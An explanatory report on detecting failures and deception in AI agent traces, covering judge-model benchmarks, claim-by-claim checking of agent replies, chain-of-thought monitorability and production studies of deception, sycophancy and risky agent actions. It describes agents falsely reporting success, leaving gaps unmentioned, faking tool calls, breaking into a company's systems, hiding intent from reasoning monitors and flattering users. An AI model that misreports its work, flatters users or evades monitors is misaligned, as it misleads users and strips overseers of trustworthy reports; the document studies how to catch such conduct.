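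The judge was more useful for counting failures across many runs than for diagnosing individual ones. In one system, all three methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, although they often made mistakes on single runs. That might be enough for an engineer deciding which agent to improve, but a customer service manager who wants to know what happened to one refund would need more.

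Later papers report higher scores, though often on different test sets. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found the critical step in 34.1% of failures on average across its tests, compared with 25.7% for the same model with a plain prompt. In *CodeTracer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 on its own scored an F1 of only 16% when identifying the incorrect steps in coding agents' runs.

It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from better reading of the traces. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Most of their failed agents had stopped too early, while the goal was still reachable. In those cases no step had made failure unavoidable, so the label went on the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end.

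They checked this by replaying each failed run from a fresh copy of the database and looking for the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a change, and on those the last-step rule was close to chance. They therefore recommend taking a method's accuracy and subtracting that of the best rule that ignores the content. By that measure, the methods they tested had no advantage on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

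Another way to test a suspected step is to change it and run the rest again. Wang and colleagues' DoVer system edits the suspected message or plan and checks whether the outcome improves. This gives stronger evidence than a judge's opinion, but it requires another run for each suspected step.

TRAIL is harder than Who&When because a run can contain many errors, and a judge has to find each one and name its type. Deshpande and colleagues collected 148 traces with 841 labelled errors. In 117 of the traces, agents researched questions from the GAIA benchmark, and in the other 31 an agent fixed software bugs from SWE-bench. The table gives joint accuracy, which requires both the right step and the right error type.

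| Judge | GAIA | SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace (2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, separate judgements of steps and whole run (2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The lower two rows come from Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. A newer model did no better than the 2025 one when it read the whole trace in a single pass, but did several times better within their system. Splitting a long trace into small judgements therefore seems to matter more than using a stronger model.

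These scores need some caution because TRAIL's joint accuracy has been defined in two ways. Madvil and colleagues define it as the share of the judge's reported errors that match a human label, while Sanayei and colleagues describe it as the share of human-labelled errors that the judge finds. If a trace has ten errors and the judge reports two, one of them correctly, it scores 50% by the first definition and 10% by the second. A judge that scores 61.6% may therefore still miss many errors, and its score may not be comparable with the 2025 result. Sauron also beat TRAIL's own judge and Gandalf on all three of the benchmark's metrics.

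No judge could reach 100% on TRAIL, because its labels are inconsistent. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a tool with malformed input. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the model's span in the next two. The same inconsistency could arise in the refund trace, where the tool's error is in the fifth span and the false reply is in the sixth.

### How the tests differ from production

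Most traces in these test sets contain failures. Failures make up 90% of Naagarajan and Streif's runs and all of Who&When's. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, 91% of the traces contain a planted fault, and 97% of TRAIL's traces contain at least one error. By contrast, harmful outputs make up only 0.002% of the fleet's traffic. A judge that flags too much loses few points on these test sets, but it would send the fleet's reviewers far too many false alarms. The share of clean traces that a judge recognises therefore matters as much as its score on faults. DeepSeek-v4-pro recognised 22 of 25 clean traces, and the smallest model recognised one.

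Planted faults are also less ambiguous than natural ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues checked that each fault had fired and left its intended signal, and repaired the injection when it had not. This makes the labels trustworthy but removes the ambiguous cases an operator would face, such as a tool that is a little slow or a record that is only partly wrong. A natural failure may also have several causes.

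Most of the labelled problems are errors rather than deception. In TRAIL, 42% are formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, and the researchers added rules such as limits on output length partly to provoke mistakes. Sauron's test included fabricated claims, which are closer to the refund agent's reply, but the researchers planted them. An agent that misleads people on its own might leave different traces, and a judge's good scores on formatting errors give little reason to expect it to recognise them.

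### How a team checks its own judge

Because published scores depend so heavily on the task, a company needs to measure its judge on its own traces, starting with human labels. Two people who know the refund process could read the same 200 traces separately and mark every false reply. Suppose each marks 10 traces, but only 6 are the same. They agree on 192 of the 200 traces, or 96%. Two people who each marked 10 traces at random would agree on 90.5% on average, so κ is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or 0.58. The two reviewers should settle what counts as a false reply before they treat the judge's disagreements with their labels as errors.

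The team then compares the judge with the agreed labels, using traces that nobody looked at while writing the judge's prompt. It should report recall and the false-positive rate separately. Estimates from small samples are uncertain. If the judge catches 45 of 50 known false replies, its recall in the sample is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The team should also compare the judge with a simple rule or the number of steps, as Naagarajan and Streif did, because a judge that can't beat those isn't worth its cost.

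Testing the judge only on known cases overstates its recall, because those cases are probably easier to notice than the ones nobody found. Reading the traces that the judge flags measures its precision but not its recall. To estimate recall, the team also has to read a random sample of the traces that the judge did not flag.

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refund requests a day. The judge flags 300, and people confirm that 240 of those contain false replies. People then read 1,000 of the 9,700 unflagged traces and find 5 more. That suggests the judge missed about 49 cases among all 9,700, so its recall is about 240 ÷ (240 + 49), or 83%. Because this estimate depends on only five cases, the true recall could be anywhere from 68% to 94%.

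The fleet's operator learns very little from the same audit because the fleet's harmful outputs are so rare. If the judge catches 18 a day and human reviewers find none in 3,000 unflagged traces, then by the rule of three the judge could still have missed about 1,000, which would put recall below 2%. To show that the judge catches at least half, reviewers would need to find no harmful outputs in a sample of about 166,000 unflagged traces. The operator can improve on this by having reviewers read more of the traces that the judge scored just below its threshold, and weighting the results as Pinterest does. The operator can also plant false replies in copies of ordinary traces and count how many the judge catches, although planted cases have the weaknesses described above.

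Any result applies only to the judge and the traffic the team tested. Naagarajan and Streif found that their text-based detector fell from an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.55 when a different model played the customer, though the agent's tasks had not changed. A judge can also give different answers when it is rerun on the same traces. When Zhang, Li and colleagues reran DeepSeek-v4-pro, its first choice of fault changed in 48% of cases, while its overall accuracy stayed within about a point. The team should therefore keep a fixed set of labelled traces and rerun the judge on it whenever the agent, the judge or the customers' requests change.

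## Can a trace show that an output was deceptive?

Comparing the refund agent's reply with the error in its tool span shows that the reply was false, whatever the model intended.

*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on agents that misreport their work, reduces this comparison to two yes-or-no questions: whether the record of the run supports that the agent completed the task, and whether the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. For the refund, the answer to the first is no and the answer to the second is yes. The paper treats that combination as a mismatch between report and record, not as evidence of intentional deception.

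### Checking a reply claim by claim

Most replies contain several claims, some of which may be true. Suppose the agent wrote, "I found your order and checked our refund policy. I've issued your $40 refund, and you'll have the money within five days." A person or a judge model can split this reply into claims, look for the span relevant to each, and label each claim as supported, contradicted or unrecorded.

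| Claim | What the trace contains | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent found the order | Lookup tool returned the order | Supported |
| The agent checked the refund policy | No call to a policy tool | Unrecorded |
| The shop issued a $40 refund | Refund tool returned an error | Contradicted |
| The money will arrive within five days | Nothing about payment times | Unrecorded |

The checker needs a rule for what counts as support. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) audited the claims in 4,140 replies from financial agents. They accepted tool outputs, retrieved text and calculations whose inputs appeared in the trace, but not the agent's own reasoning, plans or restatements. If the agent's own statements counted, a note such as "now issuing the refund" could support the claim that the refund had gone through.

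The checker also has to read the inputs of a tool call, because a call can succeed without doing what the agent says it did. In one run in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a judge model caught an agent writing in an email that it had attached a handbook when its call to the email tool contained no attachment.

"Unrecorded" is the hardest label to interpret. The agent may have invented the policy check, it may have had the policy in its instructions, or the tracing software may have missed the call. Sanayei and colleagues' Sauron system can report that an agent never used a particular tool, but that report is unverified until the checker has searched the recorded calls. A missing call contradicts the agent's account only if the agent needed that tool and the trace contains every call.

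*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that makes this search easier. The program links each conclusion to the actions, files and tests behind it, so a reviewer can work backwards from a claim instead of reading the whole run. It also marks missing or unfamiliar entries in the transcript, which helps the reviewer tell an agent's mistake from a gap in the tracing. The program copies the records exactly, but a language model chooses the links between them. A wrong link could make a false claim look well supported, so the reviewer still has to open the original record.

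### How well the check works

For some claims, ordinary code can do most of the comparison with the trace. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files. A program counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file reached the agent. A judge model then compared the number of opened files with what the agent had reported.

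In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it claimed a complete review, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. The researchers deliberately made the five tasks demanding and warn against applying the rates to other work.

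A person or a model has to match most claims to the trace. In the financial audit's sample of 2,126 claims, the judge model agreed with experts 92.3% of the time on whether the trace supported the claim. Pairs of experts agreed with each other 93.1% of the time.

Judges do much worse when they have to decide whether a whole run succeeded. Advani traced their near-chance results on customer-service runs to the confident language of the closing message. The judges rated runs with words such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened. Giving them the full task specification did not help. When each method flagged 10% of runs for review, a simple classifier trained on word frequencies caught 72% of the false claims and the best judge caught 13%, although half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

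The tasks in the two studies were too different for a direct comparison. Still, it seems safer to ask a judge whether one span supports one claim than to ask whether the agent did its job.

### Where the check fails

The trace can't show whether the money will arrive within five days as promised, because that depends on the payment company. Zhou and colleagues added a second stage for such claims, in which a model looked for evidence outside the trace. They called a claim a hallucination only if the trace did not support it and outside evidence refuted it. If they had counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination, 43% to 91% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 14.8% of claims were true but had no support in the trace, while 0.9% of replies contained a hallucination.

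A model may output a fact it learned in training without looking it up. But if the output also states that the model looked the fact up, that is a separate claim about an action, and a complete trace can show that it is false.

The check also labels a false claim "supported" if the tool's result was wrong. Agents often fail to notice such errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in 59%.

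Omissions are harder to catch because the checker starts from what the agent wrote. If the agent replies only "I found your order and it qualifies for a refund", both claims may be true, and the checker has no claim about the payment to check. To find the omission, the checker has to start from what the customer asked for and see whether the reply accounts for it.

Counting omissions as well as false claims can change which agent looks more honest. In the file reviews, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed completeness in 10% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok left the gap unmentioned in another 66%, which Opus 5 never did. Counting both, Grok misled the user in 76% of incomplete runs and Opus 5 in 59%.

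Some replies mislead without containing a false claim. "I've sent your refund to our payment system" is true if the agent called the tool, but most customers would expect to receive the money. *MCAIR*'s second question covers part of this problem because it includes what a report strongly implies, though someone still has to judge how a reader would interpret the report. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, so "I looked at every file" would have been true but quite misleading.

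Finally, the record has to be genuine. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. This is another reason to compare a trace with records that the agent can't write.

### Error or deliberate deception?

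If the check shows that the refund message was false, the model may have misread the error, or an automatic summary of the conversation may have omitted it. Training may have given the model a habit of reporting success. Or the model may have registered the failure and still told the customer that the refund had succeeded.

The trace can narrow this down a little. If the input to the final model call contains the error, no summary dropped it, but the trace can't show whether the model took the error into account. The customer's money is missing either way, but the operator needs to know the cause, because a clearer error message might prevent a misreading but wouldn't stop a model that reports success regardless.

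Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for how such a habit could form. In the first, the people or programs that score a model during training can't tell finished work from a convincing report, so a convincing report is enough to earn the reward. In the second, the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, so training never teaches it to put the work ahead of the report. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, and neither requires the model to plan a deception.

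OpenAI blamed the first problem for false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions, and responded by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.

Reviewers can also compare how often an agent falsely reports success with how often it falsely reports failure. A careless agent should sometimes report a failure that did not happen, so if nearly all of an agent's false reports are claims of success, carelessness alone is a poor explanation. However, a habit learned in training would produce the same imbalance as deliberate deception.

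### What the model's reasoning adds

The model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, is the most direct evidence of intent that a trace can hold. If the refund agent wrote "the refund failed, but I'll say it went through so the customer is happy", that would be evidence of a knowing falsehood, which the tool span and the reply could not provide. If it wrote "the refund went through", a misreading of the tool's result would be more likely. The operator may not have this text, since some providers return only a summary, as *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) notes for the Claude 4.5 models.

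In March 2025, OpenAI published work in which a less capable language model read a stronger one's reasoning and looked for misbehaviour, such as exploiting flaws in how the stronger model's training tasks were scored. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, cite this and related work as evidence that models often state such plans openly, in phrases like "Let's hack". They conclude that a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch more misbehaviour than one that sees only actions.

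Davies and Bearman (2026) explain in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that penalising particular content in a model's reasoning during training can lead the model to hide a bad intention instead of dropping it.

Reasoning text also contains admissions that the answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models with misleading hints. When the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer omitted it 55.4% of the time. In 0.5% of cases, only the answer acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8%, neither the reasoning nor the answer did.

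However, longer reasoning isn't necessarily more honest. In Advani's customer-service tests, 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's failures ended in a false claim of success, the highest share of any model tested. Its reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The model may have believed that the action had worked, but the text could equally be a justification for a conclusion it had already reached.

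### Does the reasoning reflect what drives the answer?

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines a more practical property, monitorability, as whether a monitor can use the text to tell if a model is taking dangerous actions. The paper measures whether a person can follow the text and whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to produce the output, both of which monitorability requires.

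Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran a faithfulness test particularly relevant to agents in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's political or ethical leanings. This information appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history. A judge model then checked whether the answer followed the user's leanings and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them.

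The most useful figure for an overseer is the share of all answers that follow the preference without saying so:

unrecorded influence = F × (1 − R).

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and R is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If F is 50% and R is 60%, then 20% of all answers follow the preference with no record of the decision in their reasoning.

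All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool result than when it came from the user, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

A refund error also reaches the model as a tool result, so the reasoning may be least informative where the operator most needs it. This is an extrapolation, because the study covered users' preferences, not failed actions. The results also depended partly on the judge, since a second judge model reproduced the main findings but gave higher estimates of how often every model recorded its decision.

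How a developer builds and runs a model can also affect how much its reasoning reveals. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found signs that methods for shortening the reasoning could make it less transparent, in experiments on the small model Qwen3-4B. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examined small models that run text through the same layers several times before producing each token. A monitor that saw only the final answers did much worse than one that could read the reasoning. In several examples, the answer became shorter with more loops and no longer explained how a planted cue had influenced it, although the reasoning still did.

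OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported, based largely on adversarial tests, that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though Argon's reasoning was still legible and informative.

### How much does silence prove?

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give reasoning text. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that it is useful evidence as long as it remains informative. They point out that a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down. It must therefore work through a long, difficult plan in text, which people can read by default.

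Their best experimental support is the finding that misbehaving models often describe what they are doing. The Hugging Face attack may be a practical example. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its monitoring of reasoning would likely have caught the agents' activity if it had been running. A company's judgement about a system that was switched off is weaker evidence than an actual detection.

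The opposing view is that the absence of a stated bad motive shows little. The best evidence for it is Gema and colleagues' finding that every model they tested sometimes followed a preference without recording the decision. The argument about difficult plans also doesn't apply to the refund agent, because writing one false sentence takes little planning. Korbak and colleagues accept much of this, writing that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring it "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety".

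They reply that an incomplete record can still reveal misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. Gema and colleagues found mixed support for this. Access to the reasoning helped GPT-4o-mini detect the influence of preferences from both user messages and tool results, but it detectably helped the newer GPT-5.6-Luna only with preferences from user messages.

Both positions can be right, because finding a motive in the reasoning and finding none are different kinds of evidence. Suppose 20% of an agent's false replies are deliberate, and a reader mistakenly sees a bad motive in 1% of the others. The table gives the probability that a false reply was deliberate after someone has read the reasoning. The figures are invented.

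| Share of deliberate cases in which the model states its motive | If the reader finds a motive | If the reader finds none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 94% | 9% |
| 10% | 71% | 19% |

A stated motive is strong evidence in both rows. Finding none roughly halves the probability in the first row and barely changes it in the second. But if the reader mistakenly saw a motive in 10% of the innocent cases, finding one in the second row would leave the probability unchanged at 20%. Such errors are a realistic concern because *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* found that current judge models were consistently oversensitive.

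An operator can't easily measure how often its own agent states a bad motive, because nobody knows which of its false replies were deliberate. Researchers can plant a cause for a reply and check whether the reasoning mentions it, but models differ so much that a result for one may not apply to the next. Developers could publish comparable measurements for each new model. Davies and Bearman propose five, including how faithful the reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor compared with seeing actions alone. They examined the public disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that each measurement had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five.

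## What have studies of real traffic found?

Most of the results so far come from tests in which researchers planted or provoked a fault. OpenAI and Anthropic have also measured how often some problems occur when people use their products. Three of the four main studies concern chat. The fourth concerns agents and measured how risky their actions were and how closely people supervised them, but not how often the agents misreported their work.

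### Deception in ChatGPT's replies

The closest measurement of replies like the refund agent's false one comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model. OpenAI used a monitor to check the models' chain of thought for signs of deception across a large set of conversations representative of real use. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's actions or internal reasoning. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of replies from o3 and about 2.1% from a near-final version of its successor, gpt-5-thinking.

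If these figures are right, deception was far more common than the fleet's 1 in 50,000. At 2.1%, a random sample of about 140 replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. But the total includes both minor and more serious cases. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in only one category, where it decided not to cite sources although its instructions required them, and in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite.

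OpenAI also ran tests designed to provoke deception, which gave much higher rates.

| Setting | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding task with an obstacle the agent can't overcome | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with a broken tool | 61% | 11% |
| Question about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |
| Conversations representative of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The newer model improved three- to tenfold on the tests but only about twofold on ordinary conversations. Its training may explain some of this difference. OpenAI rewarded it for admitting failure on impossible tasks, which closely resembled the tests because they involved missing access, disabled tools and missing images.

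A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14% of samples. Partly for that reason, Apollo could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in these tests than in deployment.

The figures for real use are uncertain because the monitor makes errors. On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. If both held on real traffic, false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel out, and the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%. But the internal set may well contain a higher share of deception than real traffic, in which case precision would be lower on real traffic. The Rogan–Gladen correction shows how much the estimated true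 rates depend on the monitor's false-positive rate.

| Assumed false-positive rate | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

The improvement on real conversations could therefore be much larger than the flagged shares suggest. The monitor could also miss a deceptive reply if the reasoning contained no sign of it.

OpenAI measured the same kinds of deception again, on representative prompts, for its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It added two behaviours to the original list after its researchers found them in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmation, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI also estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, so about 1 in 2,100 would not.

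For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite only the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. This gives an estimate of the new model's behavior before release, but the older model wrote all the earlier replies. An agent's false final report often depends on an earlier failed tool call, and the new model might have made a different call.

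### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress among ChatGPT users. These estimates do not measure the quality of ChatGPT's replies.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
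| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is usually higher than the share of messages because one message is enough to count a user. The definitions in the second row also differ. The user figure counts only explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

If 1 message in 10,000 truly shows signs of psychosis or mania, a false-positive rate of the same size would double the count. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially. It also notes in a separate post that signs of risk can be spread across messages that look ordinary on their own, so counting single messages can miss them.

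OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about severe mental illness or suicide and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. These are relative reductions, so without a starting rate, readers can't work out how often ChatGPT still responded badly.

Experts also disagreed about which responses were undesirable. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

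### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers then used Clio to group and summarise the behaviour.

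The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", where the AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them. Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Across all the moderate and severe cases, Claude agreed too readily with the user much more often than it invented facts.

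A high grade means only that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs. The researchers looked separately for signs of actual effects. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had acted on a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user regretted a message Claude had drafted. These are probably underestimates, because people may not return to the same conversation to describe what happened. Most users who adopted a false belief kept believing it, so they would be unlikely to complain to the company.

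Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

Human checks support the broad picture more than the exact rates. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations that people considered moderate or severe, and Opus's grade was within one level of the human grade in over 95% of cases. But moderate and severe are only one level apart. About 7,200 conversations were graded as moderate or severe reality distortion, and a rate of 0.076% implies that about 1,140 of them were severe. If Opus had wrongly graded a tenth of the other 6,000 as severe, about half of the severe cases would be mistakes, but all of those mistakes would still be within one level of the human grade.

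Some of the flags are also open to dispute. One group in the category for users who handed decisions to the AI was people asking Claude to write whole news articles. Another, meant to capture users who treated Claude as their master, included users who made Claude call them "Master".

### Risky actions by agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API, which other companies' software uses to reach Claude. Claude examined each call and its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far, then rated the call's risk and the agent's independence on scales of 1 to 10.

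Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none. People appeared to be involved less often in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%).

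The 0.8% figure depends on counting tool calls rather than runs. An agent that looks up 49 records and then emails a customer in each run takes an irreversible action in 2% of its tool calls but in every run. Anthropic couldn't count runs because it has no reliable way to link an API customer's separate requests into one session. The API customer could link them using its own traces.

The groups of actions with the highest risk scores included hiding code that steals API keys, though Anthropic believes that many of these were security tests. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or simulated. The analysis dropped small groups, as Clio does, so a dangerous practice at a single company would not appear in the results. Anthropic warns that its reassuring averages can hide the riskiest deployments.

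### How far the rates can be trusted

The table puts the main figures from the four studies side by side.

| Study | Traffic | Unit | Detection | Human checking | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Chat representative of real use | Reply | Monitor reads chain of thought | Internal set: precision 81%, recall 84% | Deception: 4.8% (o3), 2.1% (gpt-5-thinking) |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | ChatGPT | Weekly user or message | Automated flags based on written definitions | Outside experts reviewed the definitions | Possible psychosis or mania: 0.07% of users, 0.01% of messages |
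| Sharma and colleagues, January 2026 | Consumer chat with Claude | Conversation | Two Claude models in sequence | Over 95% within one level of the human grade | Severe reality distortion potential: 0.076% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Agents using Claude's API | Tool call | Claude rates each call | Comparison with internal data where possible | Irreversible actions: 0.8% |

The highest rate in the table does not necessarily indicate the worst problem, because many irreversible actions are what the customer wanted, and a person in crisis may get a good reply. None of the four studies gives the share of production agents' reports that are false, which is the figure the refund shop would most like to have.

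The rates also depend heavily on how severe a case must be to count. In the Claude conversations, including moderate cases of reality distortion as well as severe ones would raise the rate from 0.076% to about 0.48%, more than six times as high. A company could therefore report the lower rate to seem safer or the higher one to seem more vigilant, without changing its product.

Outsiders can check very little of this research. In each study, the developer used its own models or monitors to label conversations with its products, and only the developer has the text. Even Anthropic's researchers couldn't manually inspect the API data in the agent study because of privacy limits.

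Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions, so other companies can apply the same definitions to their own traffic. Two of the four researchers worked outside Anthropic. Still, other people can't repeat the count of the December conversations on the strength of the published instructions or the outside researchers' involvement.

Human labels can be wrong too. When OpenAI used a model with web access to find factual errors in ChatGPT's replies, people agreed with it on only 75% of claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to be better than people at identifying errors.

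### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

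Before the release, the model did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test relied on aggregate metrics such as thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two replies, and usage patterns. Some of the experts who spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model based on the user data. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts' impressions.

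OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes complaints that the model had become fawning. After two days of monitoring early use, internal signals and user feedback, OpenAI decided on Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

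OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI may therefore have trained the model partly to earn the same approval it then used to judge the result.

User ratings of Claude suggest that this was not limited to one update. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief also scored above average, while those that ended with users regretting an action scored well below. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful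 reply. Still, satisfaction ratings could rise while this kind of harm became more common.

The GPT-4o case is good evidence that a metric can miss a serious problem, but the problem was not rare. Testers sensed the change in tone in ordinary use, so reading a modest number of replies could have revealed it. OpenAI also doesn't credit stored traces with the discovery. People noticed the fault by talking to the model, and after the release the company monitored their feedback along with other signals.

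### Three faults at once in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three separate server bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025, and that users began reporting problems in early August. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

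InfoQ (2025) gives the details of each fault:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some output. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. Some replies contained odd characters or broken code.
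- A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips, disrupted the step that picks out the most likely next tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Individual reports showed that something was wrong but were confusing about the cause. Anthropic explained that each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates. The output corruption began only on 25 August, so someone who saw strange characters in late August couldn't have met the same fault as someone who got a weak answer two weeks earlier. Engineers had to separate the three problems before any of the complaints made sense. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident log, records that the company had found and mitigated each cause by 12 September, more than a month after the first reports.

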